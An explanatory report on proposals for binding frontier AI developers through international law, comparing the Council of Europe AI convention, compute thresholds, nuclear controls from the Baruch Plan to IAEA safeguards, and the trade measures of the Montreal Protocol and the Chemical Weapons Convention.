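# International institutions and treaties binding frontier AI developers

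## How an international rule can bind a private company

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. These companies answer mainly to the laws of the countries they work in. Since 2023, researchers, campaign groups and some politicians have proposed binding them internationally as well, through a treaty, an international body that inspects or licenses their work, or conditions that investors attach to funding. No treaty now in force limits how powerful a model a company may train.

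*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for international action and the reasons researchers give for them, which largely concern hardware and competition. AI chips come from a global supply chain, so several countries will probably have to cooperate to check compliance, and harm from AI crosses borders. A government that regulates alone also has to worry about rivals that do not, and that pressure can lead it to neglect safety.

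Nearly all frontier AI developers are under the direct legal authority of just two governments, those of the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which make the strongest public models, all have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, although Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Google's models, has its head office in London. The best Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba in Hangzhou and Moonshot in Beijing, are some months behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, an article from the legal research institute LawAI, favours slowing down but concedes the familiar objection that if everyone in Silicon Valley stopped and Chinese companies carried on, the danger might come from Chinese models instead.

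### What a state accepts when it joins a treaty

A treaty is an agreement between states, and it creates duties only for the states that accept it. Some international organisations, such as the European Union, can also join treaties, but companies cannot. Even the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals, has no jurisdiction over corporations. The draft AI treaties follow the same pattern. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would prohibit superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability across most intellectual work), defines its parties as "The States concluding this Treaty", so a laboratory could not join it.

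States join a treaty in steps that have different legal effects. A government that signs a treaty shows support for the text. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), it must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but it need not yet carry out the provisions. Ratification is the formal act by which the state consents to be bound, usually after a vote at home. In the United States, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The treaty binds the states that have ratified it once it enters into force, and most treaties require a minimum number of ratifications first. A state that has accepted a treaty as binding is called a party, and any other state, including one that has only signed, is a non-party.

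A state may sometimes join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of a particular provision for that state alone. It may also withdraw, normally after written notice and a waiting period. The length of that period matters when the forbidden activity can be finished within a few months, as a large training run can.

### Three routes from the treaty to the firm

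International rules usually bind companies through national law. A country that joins a treaty passes a statute requiring companies to follow the treaty's rules, and its own regulators and courts enforce that statute. If the country fails to pass or enforce the statute, it breaches the treaty. In some countries a treaty can take effect in court without a statute, but an AI treaty would probably need one in the United States. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that domestic courts can enforce a treaty obligation only if the treaty was meant to take effect without legislation or Congress has passed a law implementing it. National enforcement backs the rule with police, fines and licences, which no international body has. But it also depends on each government's willingness to apply the rule to firms that it may regard as national champions.

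A company can also contract directly with an international body. Deep-sea mining is the clearest case. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) treats the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind, and its parties control mining there through the International Seabed Authority. A company that wants to explore an area submits a plan of work, and a party to the convention to which it has ties of nationality or control must sponsor the application. If the Authority approves the plan, it and the company sign a fifteen-year exploration contract. The company then owes duties directly to the Authority, such as paying fees, filing annual reports and accepting inspection. The Authority can fine the company, or suspend or end its rights, for serious and persistent violations. Either side can take a dispute to a special chamber of the International Tribunal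 for the Law of the Sea.

The sponsoring state also has obligations. In 2011 the same chamber advised that a sponsor must adopt laws and administrative measures reasonably suited to making its contractor comply. If the sponsor has done this, it is not liable for damage the contractor causes anyway.

The Authority can bind miners because it controls something they need and cannot lawfully get from any party to the convention in any other way, but a state outside the convention can offer another route. In April 2025 a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for a mining permit from the United States, which never joined the convention and has its own seabed mining statute. Other subsidiaries of the firm held exploration contracts sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. Frontier developers would arguably be harder to bind than miners, because data centres stand on national territory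 and no international body owns the land or the chips. A developer would need such a body's licence only if states first made it compulsory in their own law, so the contract route would depend on the statutory one.

The remaining route is through private contracts. A lender, insurer or customer can write an international standard into a contract and refuse to deal with anyone who rejects it. Banks have done this since 2003 under the Equator Principles. For large projects in much of the world, participating banks lend only if the borrower agrees in the loan contract to meet environmental and social standards set by the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lending arm. A borrower that breaks this agreement risks default, even if local law permits what it did. Investors could similarly fund only AI companies that sign specified commitments, and they could start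 without waiting for states to ratify a treaty. But a company that dislikes the terms can look for money elsewhere, and usually only the other party to the contract can act on a breach.

### Compute, the usual thing to measure

Whichever route a rule takes, someone must be able to tell whether a company has crossed its threshold. Most proposals set the threshold in compute, the processing power used to train or run an AI model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation by a chip. Engineers estimate the total for a training run by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words) in the training data, then multiplying by about six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

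Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. At the lower rate, ten thousand H100s would complete 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month, and a single one would complete 10²¹ FLOP.

A limit on training compute can be a threshold or a cap. A threshold triggers duties. Under EU law, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as one with "systemic risk", and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report runs above 10²⁶. A cap is a legal limit on the number of operations anyone may use to train one model. Scholefield and colleagues observe that proposals for international agreements generally start lower than the national rules. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would begin regulation at 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge at 10²³, Robert Trager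 and colleagues at 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI at 10²⁵. The highest of these is ten thousand times the lowest, which is the difference between a large data centre running for a month and a single H100 chip running for as long. A lower starting point would therefore bring more companies and universities under the rule.

Compute is practical to regulate partly because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, which makes them "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from earlier work. More training compute also tends to produce a more capable model, and greater capability can bring greater risk. But this is an observed pattern rather than a law of nature, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A fixed compute threshold would therefore become laxer over time. Miotti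 and Wasil propose that states review it at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, argue for revisions as often as every couple of months.

Researchers also disagree about which compute to count. Some would include only pre-training, the first and usually largest phase. Others would add the later phases of training and the compute a model uses when it answers, since a developer can use these to improve performance without increasing the pre-training total. The alternatives to compute also have problems. The number of parameters rises with training compute but is harder to monitor, data quality has no standard measure, and a developer cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Most defenders of compute treat it only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look.

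### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

International rules that look similar on paper can differ greatly in effect, depending on four things. The first is whether the rule binds a state, a company that has itself signed something, or one side of a private contract. The second is verification, the means by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping to the rules. The third is what consequences follow for a violator and for an outsider that never joined. The fourth is whether the rule covers the United States and China.

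The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted a binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, on 17 May 2024. *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), a notice from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), describes it as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The convention is open to states outside Europe and covers AI systems from design to decommissioning.

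Parties to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence undertake to keep activities involving AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must uphold principles such as transparency, accountability and non-discrimination, and provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated. Article 16 also requires them to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to rights and democratic institutions, and to consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. The convention sets no compute threshold in FLOP and does not require a company to obtain permission before it trains a model.

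The convention gives states a choice in how they treat private companies. A party must apply it to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For every other company, Article 3(1)(b) requires the party only to address the risks in a manner consistent with the convention's purpose. The party then declares whether it will do so by applying the convention's own principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". The declarations in the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, vary widely. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private actors without qualification. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures and did not specify them. The EU will apply the principles through its existing AI Act, so a company that sells in Europe should face few new duties.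 The United States has lodged no declaration, so an American company cannot yet know which course its government would take.

In each of these declarations, a party chooses an option that the convention already offers, so the declarations are not reservations. The convention permits only one reservation, for federal states that need to protect the division of powers between their central government and their regions.

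For frontier training, the convention's exemptions matter more than the choice a party makes about how to cover private companies. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect national security. Article 3(3) also exempts research and development on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because a developer trains a model before anyone can use it, most of the work of building a more powerful model would arguably fall within this exemption, even if the United States ratified the convention and chose the strictest option for private companies.

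Verification and enforcement are light. Each party sets up its own oversight and reports periodically to a conference of the parties. The convention has no international inspectors or fines, and it does not restrict trade with non-parties.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence does not bind anyone yet. The Overheid.nl register listed 20 states and the EU as signatories in late October 2026. The United States signed on 5 September 2024, the day the convention opened for signature, while China has not signed. Only the EU has ratified it. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced.

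According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU member state is listed as a separate signatory, so unless new states sign, the three will have to come from the 15 European signatories outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland.

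Scholefield and colleagues group the convention with the OECD's AI principles and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, as international efforts that many researchers consider insufficient. These researchers object that much of this work relies on voluntary commitments or broadly defined principles. The convention binds states that ratify it, but its principles are broad.

*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that technology leaders' own warnings about the dangers of AI require urgent international legal efforts to regulate it. Harold Hongju Koh, a Yale professor, was the US State Department's Legal Adviser from 2009 to 2013, and he wrote the September 2026 paper with Beatrice Walton, a visiting lecturer at Yale. Ratification can be slow, however. The Council of Europe's convention was first ratified almost exactly two years after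 its adoption. Even faster action would achieve little at the frontier without the United States and China. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) contends that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both countries. If so, each government would still want some way to know that the other was holding back.

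## Nuclear controls from the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

Governments faced the same problem with atomic energy in 1946. The United States had the only atomic bombs, the Soviet Union was trying to build its own, and neither could easily have checked a promise by the other to stop. The controls that states built over the following decades are now a common model for AI. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" want a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the body in Vienna that inspects civilian nuclear sites.

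### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. On 14 June the American delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented the first plan to the commission. Under this plan, an international body would have owned or controlled the most dangerous parts of the technology. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

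Baruch wanted an International Atomic Development Authority to take over all atomic work that could threaten world security. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, manage every plant that made dangerous quantities of fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction), and own what those plants produced. Only the Authority could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it would fail to recognise misuse if its knowledge fell behind. Nations and their citizens could run research reactors and other less dangerous operations under licence. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and safe work was "not hard and fast" and would need constant review.

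Ownership would also simplify inspection. Where countries may run their own enrichment plants, an inspector has to work out what the operator intends to do with the product. Under Baruch's plan, only the Authority could lawfully run such a plant, so the existence of any other would be a violation.

Much of this design came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which the US State Department had published that spring. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, that report relied on transparency and cooperation between states rather than immediate punishment. Baruch added punishment by listing five offences, including unlicensed possession of bomb material and seizure of the Authority's plants, and asking states to set severe penalties for them in advance.

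Baruch also opposed letting countries use the veto to escape punishment. The UN Charter let any of the five permanent members of the Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) block enforcement action. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission. He estimated that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he thought this left too little time for debate. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

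### Why the plan failed

The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order that summer. Its draft convention would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required their owners to destroy all stocks within three months of ratification. The Security Council would have kept its power over enforcement, subject to the veto. Soviet delegates later argued that an agency acting by majority vote would amount to an American-dominated trust, because the United States could count on most of the votes. The complaint had some merit, since Baruch was asking Moscow to admit inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period.

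The veto clause troubled others too. Delegates privately called it "unrealistic" on the day of the speech, according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. By December, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands had expressed displeasure at American inflexibility, and Time's *The Inflexibles* reported that only Australia and Brazil supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. The commission nevertheless adopted a report containing the ban on vetoes on 30 December. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*.

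The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had the veto that the plan would have removed. By early 1947 the plan had no real chance of adoption, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*, although token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

It is hard to say whether a milder plan would have done better. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents from the University of Maryland Digital Archive, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even for the good of humanity. This explanation fits both sides but leaves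 out the order of the concessions, which favoured the country already ahead. A plan to place frontier AI under international control would face the same dispute over whether the leader gives up its lead before or after the others accept inspection.

In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe (2021) draw a more hopeful lesson from the period, that radical schemes for international control can gain broad support. Ten governments voted for the Baruch Plan, for example.

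### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

States founded the IAEA in 1957 with a much smaller role than the Baruch Plan had proposed for an international agency. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons, but countries and companies own and run the plants. It does its main inspection work under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970.

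The NPT divides its parties into two classes. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspection of its nuclear material. In return, it keeps the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

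The two classes accept very different levels of inspection. Non-nuclear-weapon states sign comprehensive safeguards agreements, which apply safeguards (the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection) to all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five nuclear-weapon states instead make "voluntary offers", in which each gives the IAEA a list of eligible sites and the agency chooses from it. The United States and China, whose governments have authority over nearly all frontier AI developers, are therefore among the states that the nuclear system inspects least. An AI treaty that copied the NPT's division between leading states and everyone else would place the lightest duties on the two countries that matter most.

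### How safeguards work

Under a comprehensive agreement, a state first declares its nuclear material and gives the agency design information for each facility. Operators keep accounts of what enters and leaves, and the state reports the totals. Inspectors then compare these accounts with the material. They count and weigh items, take samples, review surveillance footage and check seals for tampering.

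The central calculation is a balance for each area of a plant:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

A plant that opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure 88 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. The gap may come from measurement error, which is unavoidable in plants that handle powders and liquids, or from theft or diversion.

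The agency judges how large a gap matters by using the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

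Critics think the figures are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* cites an earlier proposal to cut the plutonium and highly enriched uranium figures to about an eighth, which would bring plutonium down to roughly 1 kg.

The frequency of inspections depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 months for material in spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways a state could deceive inspectors, including falsifying records, borrowing material from another plant for the day of the visit, and replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies.

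If inspectors find that a state is breaking its agreement, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The board can demand that the state comply and can report it to the Security Council. Only the Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and the veto that Baruch wanted to remove still applies there.

The IAEA reported that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. It does this on a modest budget. The IAEA's *Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification, or roughly €130,000 for each location. The agency's total resources for 2026 are €759 million, but that includes activities for which it still has to find donors.

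Member states have frozen the IAEA's regular budget in cash terms, cutting 3.8 percent a year from the original proposal. The G-77 (2026), a group of developing countries, noted in May that the draft 2027 budget again omits the adjustment for inflation. According to the IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025), the agency had 1,136 regular professional staff in June 2025, not counting support staff. Another 199 professional posts were vacant, some because the agency had delayed hiring to save money.

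### Four tests of the system

Iraq exposed the largest gap in the original design, which was that accounting for declared material could not reveal an undeclared plant. Iraq had joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited its declared material at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, and that material was in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha and at undeclared sites. The scale of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave inspectors far wider access as a condition of the ceasefire.

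The IAEA responded with a reform programme in 1993 and a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol reports on much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that involves no nuclear material. It also lets inspectors visit more places at short notice, often 24 hours. With both the protocol and the state's comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, the agency can look for undeclared activity across the whole country. If it finds no sign of such activity, it can conclude that all of the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. But each state decides whether to accept the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it voluntarily for some periods, but never ratified it.

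In North Korea the inspectors did detect a problem. The country joined the NPT in 1985 and let inspectors in from 1992. Their samples suggested it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in 1993, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, and froze its reactors the following year under a deal with the United States. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, declared its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, first in response to missile launches in July and then to the bomb test.

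The NPT lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal (Finke, 2026), but the dispute has not affected the country's nuclear weapons. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that the remaining parties have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

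India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed it. IAEA inspectors visit only the items that each country has agreed to place under safeguards. The IAEA concluded that those items remained in peaceful use in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. That conclusion does not rule out weapons programmes at other facilities, which the agreements do not cover.

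Iran is the current test of these controls. The agency stopped its verification work there when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, followed by the United States on 22 June. It had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Seventeen months later it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

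The agency resumed some inspections in Iran after the 2025 strikes but stopped them again in February 2026, when a second war broke out. In June its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that the agency had been unable to verify 440 kg of highly enriched uranium for almost a year (IAEA, 2026). The agency had earlier recorded this stock as enriched to up to 60 percent, so it contains roughly 260 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November meeting. Grossi calls access a legal obligation, but the agency cannot force Iran to grant it.

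Iran also shows that states can design an agreement so that a veto cannot block penalties. When the Security Council endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015, it agreed that a complaint by any participant would bring back earlier UN sanctions unless the Council voted to keep them suspended. A veto could then block a vote to continue the suspension, but it could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, which restored a ban on all Iranian enrichment. The *U.S. Statement* to the IAEA board that November welcomed the restored ban. The automatic penalties solved Baruch's problem with the veto but did not secure compliance. Russia and China rejected the snapback as invalid, and Iran still kept inspectors away from the bombed sites.

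### The case for an equivalent agency for AI

OpenAI's leaders wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, spoke favourably of the idea the following month. Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian and military uses, and both can do harm across borders. Rival states have also admitted IAEA inspectors to sensitive sites for decades, and Finke argues that the fear of nuclear war persuaded governments to accept inspections they might otherwise have rejected as costly or intrusive. He assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would have a comparable fear.

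Much of the argument depends on that assumption. The negotiators of 1946 had seen what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* observes that a future technology may cause no such visible harm before governments try to control it. Limits on AI could also cost a country economic growth, whereas a country that gives up nuclear weapons can keep its power stations.

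Some proposals are closer to Baruch's Authority than to the IAEA. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Miotti and Wasil to reserve all training above 10²⁴ FLOP for a single multinational consortium, while Bilge would assign runs above 10²³ FLOP to a joint international laboratory. Any other run above the threshold would be a breach whatever its purpose, an advantage Baruch claimed for his own plan. But the leading countries and their companies would have to hand over the training itself, which is more than the NPT required of any nuclear power.

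### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1946 the American government owned its bombs and the plants that made them, so it could offer to hand them over. Private companies own most frontier models, so a government would have to compel the companies by law to hand them over. Private ownership need not prevent inspection, though. The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors and fuel plants, because a state that signs a safeguards agreement must give it access to them. AI companies may resist inspection more than nuclear companies do, since inspectors examining their training methods would see the secrets that keep them ahead of competitors.

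A deeper difficulty is that trained models can be copied. To make bomb material, a state must mine and enrich uranium, or irradiate it in a reactor and extract the plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* notes that these processes can leave lasting contamination. Material accounting works because plutonium removed from one store must end up somewhere else. A model, however, is a file of numbers that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place, so a year-end inventory would still match the books.

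Civilian use of AI is also far wider than that of nuclear technology. More than a billion people use AI, and the chips that train a frontier model can also run a customer service program or a weather forecast. Nuclear technology has a milder version of this problem, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear inspectors can measure the enrichment level, which shows how near the uranium is to weapons use. Tests of AI models give no comparable measurement. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI Security Institute as saying that current evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

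This leaves AI without a natural counterpart to fissile material, which is scarce, is needed for every nuclear weapon, and has few other uses outside reactors. Defenders of an AI agency reply that advanced chips can serve as one because they are scarce and countable. An agency could keep an account for each country using the same balance as for plutonium, adding chips made or imported and subtracting chips exported or scrapped.

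Inspectors could account for chips as they do for nuclear material, but only up to a point. Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, because they are the equipment that makes the dangerous product. An inspector who knows that a company has 100,000 chips still needs some way to inspect the data centre to find out what they are computing. Developers can also rent chips over the internet, so the company may be in a different country from the data centre. After training, a copy of the model can run on a small fraction of the hardware that produced it, so an agency that had tracked every large cluster could still miss it.

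A significant quantity for chips would also be harder to set. Physics puts a lower limit on the material needed for a bomb, and critics' figures differ from the IAEA's by a factor of about eight, while the compute thresholds in proposed AI agreements differ by a factor of ten thousand. Finke expects AI to keep improving even under a compute cap below what developers now commonly use, because better data and algorithms would partly compensate. Annual inspections, which suit low-enriched uranium, would come too late for AI because a large training run can finish in about a month.

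Chips give an agency one form of pressure that inspection lacks, because suppliers can refuse to sell them. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common conditions for nuclear exports, including IAEA safeguards in the buyer's country. However, the group's guidelines are not a treaty, and in 2008 its members exempted India from the requirement to place all its nuclear activities under safeguards, although India had not joined the NPT or given up its weapons.

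## Trade limits on non-members in the ozone and chemical weapons treaties

Two treaties go further than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines by legally binding their members to limit trade with states that have not joined. These limits are called non-party trade measures. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons. Both treaties regulate products that private companies make, and the United States and China are parties to both.

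### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The gases drift into the upper atmosphere and break down ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required industrial countries to halve their CFC use over about 12 years.

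The ozone treaty caps each party's production and consumption. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes of CFCs, imports 20 and exports 50 consumes 70. The economist Scott Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that the cap on consumption helps reduce leakage, the shift of production to countries outside a treaty. A party cannot simply close its factories and import the same gas.

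The 1987 version of the Montreal Protocol's *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), required every party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Only developing countries had to ban exports to non-parties, starting in 1993. The current version, also from UNEP, requires every party to ban both imports and exports. Parties must also refuse new subsidies, credit and insurance for exports that would help a non-party make the chemicals. Most parties also ban imports from non-parties of listed products that contain the chemicals.

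A non-party can avoid the trade bans if it submits data showing that it follows the rules and the parties find that it does. A party that has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical, so existing members that decline any new amendment risk trade bans too.

Developing countries had reasons besides the trade limits to join the Montreal Protocol. They had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' compliance costs. Governments had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to Barrett. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the fund was created, so it is hard to separate the effect of the trade threat from that of the money.

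The parties have tightened the rules over time through five amendments, which add chemicals and bind only the states that ratify them, and six adjustments, which speed up existing schedules and bind every party without a new ratification. The treaty now covers nearly 100 chemicals. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The newest amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced earlier refrigerants and do not harm ozone but warm the climate. It had 172 ratifications by January 2026, and its trade bans start in 2033.

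The protocol has 198 parties (197 states and the European Union) and was the first UN treaty to be ratified universally, according to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*. Global emissions of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in foam, fell from roughly 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s to about 54,000 in the decade to 2012. The atmospheric level of HCFCs, the first generation of substitutes, has also begun to fall, so far by about three quarters of a percentage point, according to Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*.

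### An unreported source of CFC-11

Parties report their own production and trade, and the Montreal Protocol has no inspectors to check the figures. In 2018, scientists led by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration found that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as it had before. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, although countries were reporting almost no production.

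A year later, researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They could not locate the source of the rest. Campaigners had meanwhile found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the gas. China stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to around their earlier level.

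This was a partial success for the treaty. Scientists outside the reporting system detected the breach, and the country involved acted without facing a trade ban. But detection took about five years, and it was possible only because CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, where any well-equipped laboratory can measure it. This method would not detect a secret AI training run, which emits no such gas.

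### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches companies

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention may not develop, make, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They must destroy any they own and destroy or convert the factories that made them, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance by the convention's 193 parties.

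Much of this work concerns ordinary businesses, because weapons and everyday goods share ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can be turned into mustard gas in one step. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules and applies the strictest rules to those with the fewest peaceful uses.

| Schedule | Examples | A site must usually declare its activity above | Routine inspections usually begin above | Trade with non-parties |
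|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | 100 grams a year | Any declared site | Banned |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne a year | 10 tonnes a year | Banned since 2000 |
| 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year | Allowed with an end-use certificate |

These thresholds work much like the compute thresholds in AI proposals, since a small laboratory can ignore rules that a large plant must follow. But the schedules only determine who must report and accept routine visits, while the ban itself covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. The ban therefore covered the Novichok nerve agent that attackers used in Salisbury, England, in 2018, although it was not on any schedule. The parties added the Novichok group to Schedule 1 the following year. An AI treaty that relied on a compute threshold alone would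 have no such general rule to cover a dangerous model built with less compute.

The OPCW cannot fine a company, so each state must turn the rules into national law, and many have not finished. In July 2024, 128 parties had laws covering all the required initial measures, 36 had laws covering some of them, and 29 had no legislation, according to OPCW (2024). In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *15 C.F.R. Part 710* (2006) requires companies to give notice at least 45 days before exporting or importing nearly any amount of a Schedule 1 chemical. That leaves the government time to meet the convention's 30-day deadline, which appears in the treaty text from India's national authority, NACWC. The same text limits each state to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals and bars buyers from passing them on to a third country.

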